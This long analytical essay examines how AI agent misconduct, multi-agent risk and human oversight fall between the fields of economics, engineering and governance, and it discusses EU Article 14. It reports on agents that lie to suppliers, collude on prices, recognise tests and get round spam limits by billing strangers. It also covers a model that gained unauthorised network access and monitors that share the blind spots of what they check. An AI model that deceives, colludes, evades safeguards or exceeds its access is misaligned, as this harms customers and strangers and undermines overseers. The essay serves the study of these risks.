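Ordinary business is well within the UN panel's scope, and an alignment problem could grow there without a war or a single dramatic failure. Suppose a developer builds an agent to order stock and set prices for grocers. In the laboratory it breaks a rule in one task out of 10,000, which seems good enough to sell. Five thousand shops each give it 20 tasks a day, so the copies together break a rule about ten times a day. The shops keep the versions that earn the most and rarely check how they do it. The copies have the same faults and react to each other's prices. After some years, few of the shops employ anyone who could order stock by hand.

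The example is invented, but researchers have studied most of its steps, usually in separate fields. An assessment body with separate groups would probably divide them like this:

| Step | Group that would normally study it | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| One copy passes its tests | Capabilities | From economists: which jobs firms will give the agent, and under what pressure |
| Many firms deploy copies | Economic impacts | From engineers: how often agents break rules at work |
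| Competition rewards results over conduct | Economic impacts | From engineers: how training for results changes an agent's behaviour |
| Copies share faults and interact | Capabilities or security | From economists: how many firms use the same model, and which markets connect them |
| People lose the skill or power to step in | Governance | From economists: how fast firms shed staff. From engineers: how hard the agents are to stop |

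### What a test of one agent leaves out

A developer can test the grocers' agent thoroughly and still not learn what happens to prices when every shop in a town uses it. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of single agents cannot predict dangers that arise when agents interact, such as collusion or one agent's error spreading to others.

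Even the result for a single agent may not carry over to real work if the model recognises the test. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run businesses, has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it by its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, finds its own suppliers and orders by email. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, recognised the test and recalled details from the published paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

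Some of the model's suspicions were correct, since the test includes dishonest suppliers. But engineers can't tell from such a run how the model would treat a real supplier, and economists can't tell how much it would earn in a real shop.

### Whether competition rewards bad conduct

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competition changes a model's behaviour. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing versions of sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on each pair and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news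 stories, and used a stronger model to check the results for harmful content.

With text feedback, the models changed as follows:

| Model and task | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
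| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harm rose on nine of the ten measures, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case had a silicone body, which the product description did not mention.

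Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 14% increase. The abstract makes the trade-off between gains and harms look more consistent than it was, because it pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes was Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation was Qwen's. Harms also did not always come with gains. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its success in sales hardly changed.

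Human buyers preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated customers could return a disappointing product or warn their friends. Real firms that depend on repeat business might train their agents differently.

Results from Vending-Bench, which tested much stronger models, are more mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

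These lies sometimes worked. One supplier matched a price that Opus had invented. But lying was not necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, averaging $15,515, while Opus 5.5 averaged only $9,235. The worry is that an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have had little reason to prefer Astra to GPT-6 Sol, which did lie and averaged $14,428.

### Copies with the same faults

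Firms that buy agents from the same developer get agents with the same weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives a small example from a real shop that an AI shopkeeper ran in the company's offices. The shopkeeper had been too generous to customers, so Anthropic gave it an AI manager. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributed the manager's blind spots to both agents running on the same model.

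When an employee offered to fix a price for a large delivery of onions the following January, neither the shopkeeper agent nor its manager agent objected. Another employee had to tell them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. A second safeguard adds little if it fails for the same reason as the first. Here both agents were too eager to please, and nobody lost much, but a bank that used one copy of a model to check another copy's payments could make the same mistake with larger sums. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as researching costs before quoting a price, helped more than the manager did.

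### Copies that react to each other

Agents can also jointly harm people when each does what its owner asked. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its rival was a computer. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating.

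In the paper's main model of demand, a product that costs 1 to make sells for about 1.47 when each of the two firms sets its most profitable price given the other's price. A monopolist who controlled both firms would charge about 1.92, roughly 30% more, and their combined profit would be about 50% higher.

Fish and her co-authors ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4. The first set repeated that the agent should not undermine profit, and the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level under both. Under the first set, profits came close to a monopolist's, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would choose. A shopkeeper could write either set without thinking about competition law.

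To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers read the agents' notes. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 leaned towards avoiding them. The researchers then rewound the experiment, replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences and let it continue. It set substantially higher prices than before, which is good evidence that the written concern affected the decision. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut or rise by moving their own prices in the same direction for several rounds.

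The results held when the two firms had unequal demand or used different pricing systems, and also with the newer GPT-5.2. However, a simulated market with two firms is very different from real retail, where a new shop can open and undercut both.

These agents were misaligned only in the broader sense, which also counts the intentions of people other than the user. A group of engineers who tested only whether the agents followed instructions would have found no problem, even though an economist would have seen customers overpaying.

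Agents that can talk to each other sometimes collude openly. In another version of Vending-Bench, models run rival machines and can exchange emails. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so capable agents in a market do not inevitably collude.

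### A taxonomy of multi-agent risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts such problems into three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when two delivery agents each leave a parcel for the other to collect. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when others need them to compete.

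The taxonomy also has seven risk factors, any of which could contribute to these failures. The examples here return to the invented grocers:

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A supplier's agent knows that a product is faulty and the shop's agent doesn't |
| Network effects | One agent's false report of a shortage spreads to hundreds of others |
| Selection pressures | Shops keep the agents that mislead customers most profitably |
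| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's orders so fast that small changes in demand empty the warehouses |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or carry out threats that nobody can cancel |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents together pursues something that no single agent was pursuing |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker splits a fraud into steps that look harmless to each agent |

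Assessing several of these examples requires an economist to estimate how likely they are and an engineer to judge whether the agents would behave that way. Hammond and his co-authors discuss the implications for safety, governance and ethics under separate headings, much as an assessment body might. But they apply the same list of failures to all three, which suggests that separate chapters do little harm if they start from a common description of the problem.

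One kind of failure can also lead to another. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated businesses run by AI agents and found that poor coordination along a supply chain often bankrupted them. Financial pressure could then change which tools an agent chose to recover its losses, and some of the options were illegal. This is a laboratory result, and the researchers had made the illegal options available.

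### Losing influence without a rebellion

All these failures are easier to repair while people can still step in. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose that ability bit by bit, without any sudden advance in AI or any system turning openly hostile.

Kulveit and his co-authors start from why large institutions serve people at all. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people who are badly treated can withhold something of value. If AI systems do most of the work, firms and governments have less to lose by ignoring them. People who lose influence in one place then find it harder to defend their influence elsewhere. A company that no longer depends on its staff, for example, may have the money and the motive to lobby for weaker labour laws. Kulveit and his co-authors present this as a generalisation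 of earlier research that had looked at societal systems in isolation, so their claim is about a cross-cutting risk.

One objection is that people would keep their property and their votes. A retired shareholder, for example, does no work for a company and still receives dividends. The reply is that shares and votes have value only while courts and governments enforce them, and a government that depends on taxes from automated firms might have less reason to. Some oil-funded states do treat their citizens badly. Norway doesn't, and it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, so existing institutions may matter more than the reply implies.

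People might let this happen even if obedient AI advisers warned them, because a warning doesn't remove the pressure to compete. A grocer who knows that automation is bad for the town may still automate because the shop across the road has done so. People have often dealt with this sort of trap by passing laws, as they did with child labour, so anyone making this argument needs to explain why that would fail this time. Kulveit and his co-authors think prevention is possible, but expect it to take international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research.

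A further criticism concerns the word "gradual". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume technology keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. If millions of people lost their incomes, the resulting crisis might well interrupt the investment that AI depends on. Defenders could reply that a crisis can also speed up automation, because firms under pressure look for savings. Nobody has enough evidence to say which effect would be larger.

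The argument covers how the loss could happen but includes no estimate of its probability. An assessment body could at least track early signs, such as how many firms could run for a week without their agents, or how many of an agent's decisions a person still approves. A governance group would have to get the figure on firms from economists. Even small trials can go without human approval. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' real belongings without asking the owners to confirm the sales.

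### Trials with real money, and commercial use

Laboratory results show what agents can do under particular conditions. Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from trials that researchers set up with real money and from reports by people who use agents for their own purposes.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, a computer, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Qwen 3.8 offered to audit people's software. When email providers limited its messages, it switched to sending invoices, because the payment company would deliver them. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 collected 373 addresses from a public thread for job seekers and sent them advertisements. One recipient complained of getting about three a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped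 both agents and cancelled the invoices. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers.

Nobody had told these agents not to send spam, but they worked around limits that existed to prevent it. Nearly all the harm fell on strangers, and the owner's accounts would not have shown it.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a newer trial with stricter rules. Andon Labs had three models start five businesses each at the end of November 2026, with $1,000 per business. It banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Every business lost money, from $18 to $503 according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on forms, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising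 and sold nothing. It also read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Clear rules may have prevented worse conduct, but the earlier trial used different models, so the comparison can't establish this.

The best evidence on ordinary use is still the 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found in posts on X. These incidents show that agents sometimes act against instructions, but not how often they do so per task. Fish and her co-authors cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that profit margins grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This evidence comes from real markets, but it doesn't show that agents colluded, because better software could also raise margins by predicting demand. Several airlines have recently begun to use generative AI for pricing, which may soon allow a more direct test.

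### Where misconduct would enter an economic model

Economists often model automation one task at a time. A firm compares the cost of having a person do a task, H, with the cost of having a machine do it, K, and automates if K is lower. The gain for the whole economy is then roughly the share of tasks that firms automate multiplied by the average saving. Daron Acemoglu used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks and cut their costs by about 14.4%, which would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years.

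In this calculation, a machine costs a certain amount and does the task. To allow for misconduct, let p be the probability that an agent breaks a rule during a task, L the firm's resulting loss, and m the cost of checking its work. The firm should automate only if:

K + m + pL < H

Suppose a person costs $30 per task and an agent $10. Checking the agent's work costs $5 per task, and in 2% of tasks the agent does something that costs the firm $200. The agent's average cost is then $10 + $5 + $4, or $19, so automation saves $11 per task instead of $20. If savings fell by the same proportion for every task in Acemoglu's estimate, the gain in productivity would fall from 0.66% to about 0.36%.

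Now suppose that each incident also costs other people $600. This adds an expected $12 per task, bringing the total cost to society to $31. The firm will automate because it pays only $19, although society would be slightly better off if a person did the work. The strangers who received Qwen's invoices bore a cost of this kind.

All these figures are invented, and the main difficulty is p. It may vary with how hard firms compete and how much work they automate. If so, an average value for p would miss the covariance between misalignment and adoption. Economists know how to include a covariance term, but they would need engineers to estimate it for particular kinds of work, and the engineers would need access to firms that record their agents' mistakes.

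Acemoglu's paper accounts for some harmful uses of AI, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. But in those cases the system does what the firm wants, and the harm comes from the purpose the firm chose.

### Economists who weigh growth against catastrophe

The economist Charles Jones considered growth and danger from AI together in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where he asked how long a society should use a technology that makes it much richer but might kill everyone.

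Let g be the yearly growth that AI brings and δ the yearly chance that it ends humanity. One more year of AI raises consumption by g, but risks everything that people value about being alive. Jones measures the latter by v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Society should continue while g is greater than δ × v, and stop when:

v = g/δ

Jones takes v to be about 6 today. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop when v reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while life remains precious. How fast it rises makes an enormous difference:

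- If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should run AI for 40 years. People would become about 55 times richer, but would face a one in three chance of extinction along the way.
- If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster, by a measure that many economists consider realistic, society should stop after about four and a half years. People would be 57% richer, with a 4% risk of extinction.

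Jones also found that people should accept much larger risks if AI could greatly extend their lives. So even if engineers could estimate the danger perfectly, that would not settle how much risk to accept, which also depends on how people value consumption and survival.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that spreads through many industries and may turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns more about the danger over time, but some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back after a disaster, like a grocer with no staff left who can order stock. In the model, it is therefore best to adopt gradually at first and usually faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. Firms that don't pay for all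 the damage adopt too quickly, and one rule for every industry is generally not enough to correct this.

These papers are strong evidence against the claim that separate disciplines cannot study growth and catastrophe together. Both appeared in the same economics journal almost two years before the UN panel's July report, so the panel's economists could have found them without help from another working group. If the panel's forecasts left out the link between growth and catastrophe, the division into working groups is a poor explanation for the omission.

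However, both papers leave the reader to supply a number for the danger. Jones assumes the 1% risk to show how the trade-off works, and Acemoglu and Lensman were concerned mainly with people misusing AI. Neither model includes an agent that quietly overcharges customers or deletes a client's files while the economy grows. Economists have given more attention to the possible end of humanity than to this everyday misconduct, which is easier to measure and would affect a ten-year forecast sooner.

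## Rules that depend on human oversight

A firm whose AI agent bills strangers or overcharges customers can limit the damage if somebody notices in time and switches the agent off. Many laws and company policies let a firm use an AI system on condition that people can understand, correct and stop it. Their drafters assume that people can, much as climate mitigation scenarios assumed that large-scale carbon removal would be available. Technical researchers report that people cannot yet do these things reliably with capable agents. A government that reads only the legal analysis will then overestimate how well such rules protect people.

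### What Article 14 requires

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their purpose. National Law Review lists uses including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. A system that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but the grocers' ordering agent probably isn't, even if thousands of shops depend on it.

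The duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Before selling the system, the provider must also identify suitable oversight measures. It builds some of them in "when technically feasible" and may leave others to the deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. Agent Liability EU, a website about the Act, describes this as a staffing obligation.

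The law lists five things these people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each is harder with an agent than with a system that only gives advice.

| What overseers must be able to do | Difficulty with a capable agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Stay aware that they may rely on it too much | People can know this and still follow a wrong suggestion |
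| Interpret its output correctly | Its written reasoning may not reflect what led to its action |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | It may already have sent the email or made the payment |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Other copies may keep running, and half-finished work may be unsafe to leave |

The requirement is much more specific for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can easily establish whether two people signed, but it is harder to establish whether they would have noticed a false match, and the article does not require anyone to test this.

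### A later start and unfinished standards

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force a week earlier and postponed it. Stand-alone systems, such as the one that ranks job applicants, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Until those dates, a firm can sell or use a high-risk system in the EU without meeting the article's requirements.

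Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how fast they must be able to stop a system. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and regulators presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard complies with the part of the law that standard covers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk rules to when standards and support tools became available, as FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes. Even without standards, the rules would have applied from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products. Legislators dropped the link and fixed those dates, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has written a guideline on how to meet Article 14 that lists relevant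 standards.

The proposal would have let the rules start sooner if the standards were ready early, while fixed dates make it easier for firms to plan. Under either approach, the oversight duty could take effect before anyone had explained how to meet it. Tying the start date only to the standards would avoid that problem, but firms could then keep selling systems without adequate oversight while the standards were delayed.

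The delay is also long compared with the pace of the technology. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held over the sixteen months by which legislators postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, an overseer who had to follow an hour of an agent's work in August 2026 would have to follow five to sixteen hours of it by December 2027. Software tasks may not be typical of high-risk uses, but standards for supervising the systems of 2026 could be out of date by the time the rules apply.

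### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, made the most thorough case against this kind of rule before capable agents existed. His 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and compared the role they give people with research on how people actually use algorithms. He found that some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the machine, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

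Green concluded that the policies have two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, and they are poor at judging when to overrule it. Explaining the algorithm's output does not reliably help.

The second flaw follows from the first. A policy that nominally puts a person in charge makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame when it does harm. For example, an official who approved a wrongful benefit cut may have had two minutes to look at the case and no way to check the score. Green made a similar point about the people who review banned Gmail accounts, saying they work on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

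A later experiment shows how large the effect can be among trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%, although they could have reached the right answer by reading the scans themselves.

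Reviewers who catch only some errors are still useful. Suppose a bank's AI agent prepares 1,000 payments a day and gets 20 wrong. If a clerk who must approve each payment catches half of the mistakes, 10 wrong payments go out instead of 20. But if the bank's staff sent only six wrong payments a day when they prepared payments by hand, the bank now makes more mistakes than before. The harm comes from allowing the agent because a clerk reviews its payments, without finding out how many mistakes the clerk misses.

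This research has limits as evidence about agents. The experiments Green reviewed date from 2022 or earlier, and most concerned systems that scored or classified something. An agent that takes hundreds of steps is probably harder to follow than a single score, but some of its work, such as code, can be tested automatically before a person sees it. The radiologists' test also contained many more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

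Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, so its drafters knew of the psychological evidence. The article is still weak because they judged that awareness would help, and the research suggests it does not help enough.

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nobody could have told the drafters how agents behave at work. By the summer of 2026, researchers had published plenty of evidence that agents sometimes disobeyed instructions or recognised tests. Legislators amended the Act that summer, but they changed only when Article 14 starts to apply, not what it requires. They may have overlooked the evidence, or they may have wanted to keep a law about deadlines and simplification from reopening the rest of the Act. Overlooking the evidence would be a failure to pass it between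 subjects, but limiting the scope of the amendment would not.

### A requirement that nobody can measure

The UN panel found in July 2026 that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement. It said nobody has set concrete expectations for when people should intervene, which of an agent's actions they must be able to reverse, or who is accountable when agents direct other agents. The panel also said that institutions built to oversee fixed models, with a person approving the output, do not suit agents that act in the world.

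Measurable expectations might look like this for the bank:

- Intervention: each month the bank secretly plants 100 errors among the agent's payments, and the clerks must catch at least 90.
- Reversibility: the bank must be able to recall any payment made in the past 24 hours.
- Accountability: one named manager answers for the agent and any other agents it uses, and must show in a drill that all of them stop within a minute.

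These thresholds are invented, and setting real ones would take both engineers and people who know the work. An engineer can say how quickly every copy of an agent can stop, but someone who runs payments has to judge how much damage the agent could do in the meantime, and whether stopping halfway through a batch is worse than letting it finish.

The panel counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI and found that their effects in practice are rarely measured. Some include no means of measurement, and others cover only inputs. For instance, a regulator might count how many overseers have attended a course but not how many errors they catch. The panel warned that without effective measurement, governance could become symbolic.

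It also advised concentrating human attention on tasks that are highly uncertain, depend heavily on context, call for ethical judgement or are hard to check automatically, rather than spreading it evenly. The bank's clerk might do more good by studying the day's ten strangest payments than by approving all 1,000. But a rule that a person must approve every payment is easier to write and inspect, so lawmakers may prefer it even when it works less well.

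These warnings appear in both the governance section of the panel's report and its findings on agents. Specialists in both fields evidently reached the same view, so dividing the panel into working groups did not hide the problem.

Catching an error also depends on somebody looking in the right place, and even a leading developer can take months to notice that its own model has done something serious. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three other incidents, but the scan left out a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator,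 and found the January incident in it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. No human team could have read so much, so the company relied on one AI system to check others. That may be the only practical way to supervise so many agents, but the human overseer of Article 14 would then often be supervising another machine's judgement. If the checking model has the same blind spots as the agents, as Anthropic's shopkeeper and its AI manager did, more checking by that model won't help.

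### Low risk for the wrong reason

Developers also write policies that rely on safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, gives several reasons why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. These include that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. If a model did have the severe, hidden kind, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The company raised its rating of the overall risk from very low in February to low in August.

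METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

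People who write rules need to know why the risk is low. If models have caused no catastrophe because they weren't capable of one, we can learn little from their record about whether people could have stopped them. A legislator who reads only that the risk is low might conclude that the safeguards work and require every company to adopt them. The rule would then depend on the part of the argument that METR trusted least, and it would fail just as models became capable enough to make it necessary.

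Models are quickly becoming more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI could speed up research, including AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Researchers are studying how a weaker supervisor (a person or a less capable model) can check a stronger system, but they don't yet have a method that a law could safely rely on.

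Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its comments and kept their conclusions. Since they had to take most of the company's evidence on trust, their doubts about its monitoring are more telling than their agreement that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to another reason for doubt, the risk report's disclosure that agents had once run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources.

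### Whether a rule may demand what does not yet exist

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that a law can require something engineers don't yet know how to do. In 1970 the US Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% within about five years, which no manufacturer knew how to do in mass production. The carmakers protested and won extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. If Congress had required only what was already possible, manufacturers would have had little reason to develop anything better.

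A rule that requires reliable human oversight can give companies a reason to invest in it, because those that achieve it first can sell where their rivals can't. The rule can also protect people even if nobody ever achieves such oversight, provided the law bars a system until its provider complies. On this view, when technical researchers say that reliable oversight doesn't exist, that is a reason to keep agents out of high-risk work, not to drop the rule.

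Both effects depend on whether anyone can tell that a company has failed. An inspector could put a 1975 car on a test stand and measure its exhaust emissions, but nobody has an equivalent test for oversight. A provider that must show "effective" oversight can therefore write a manual, add a stop button and declare that it complies. Improving the paperwork is then the cheapest way to satisfy the rule, and a company gains no advantage over its competitors by spending more on real oversight.

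It also matters whether the rule makes use conditional on oversight, and who decides that the condition holds:

| Rule or proposal | Must oversight come before use? | Who decides whether it is good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, general duty | Yes, before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | For most stand-alone systems, the provider itself |
| Article 14, remote biometric identification | Yes, two people must confirm each match, with exceptions | The people who check the match |
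| Green's proposal for government algorithms | Yes, with evidence that the oversight works | The public, through a democratic review |
| Anthropic's current scaling policy | No promise to slow down or stop on its own | The company |

On a strict reading of Article 14, a provider should not sell a system for a high-risk use if no combination of measures would let people oversee it effectively. The words "when technically feasible" would then qualify only the measures a provider builds in, not the basic duty to design for effective oversight. On a looser reading, the provider can say that a built-in safeguard was not feasible, tell the deployer to have someone watch the system, and sell it anyway. Regulators and courts haven't yet had to choose between these readings, and the standards will influence which one prevails.

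Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies instead of assuming that people can oversee an algorithm. Before adopting one, an agency would have to justify using it at all and present evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it. An equivalent rule for the bank's agent would require results from the planted errors before the agent handled customers' money. This would keep the incentive to improve oversight while making its failures visible. It would also be slow, and an agency might struggle to produce good evidence about an agent whose developer updates it every few weeks.

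Company policies have moved the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a public exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy. Calvin criticised the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which governs how the company handles increasingly capable models. He said it dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company has far more influence on its industry's safety standards if its models are among the most advanced.

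That argument may be right about influence, and Anthropic can still decide to hold a model back. But a voluntary promise to stop was the part of the policy that would have protected people if the safeguards proved inadequate. The UN panel observed that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, and that they set those thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

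*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, is Andy Burnham's call of 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement, the Manchester Compact, on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Countries could endorse the principle at once, but to tell whether a company was keeping to it, independent checkers would need to know which systems people must be able to stop, how quickly, and what test would prove it. If the negotiators leave those questions to a later technical annex, they should also say whether companies may deploy the most capable agents before the annex exists.

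## Where technical safety and ethics meet

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their welfare. It can weaken human oversight, because people may not want to correct a system that keeps telling them they are right, and oversight works only if they do. AI safety engineers can treat sycophancy as a fault in training and AI ethics researchers as a harm to chatbot users. Because it is both, it is a useful case for asking whether an assessment that separates the two fields would hide anything.

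### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 widely used models with advice from people. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also took the writer's side in 51% of posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

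They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got a franker one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic group also rated the chatbot's answers higher and trusted it more. The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, so it can't show whether they later behaved differently.

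People's liking for agreement matters because developers train models on people's preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this happens in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The further one answer's score is above another's, the more likely people are to prefer it.
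3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

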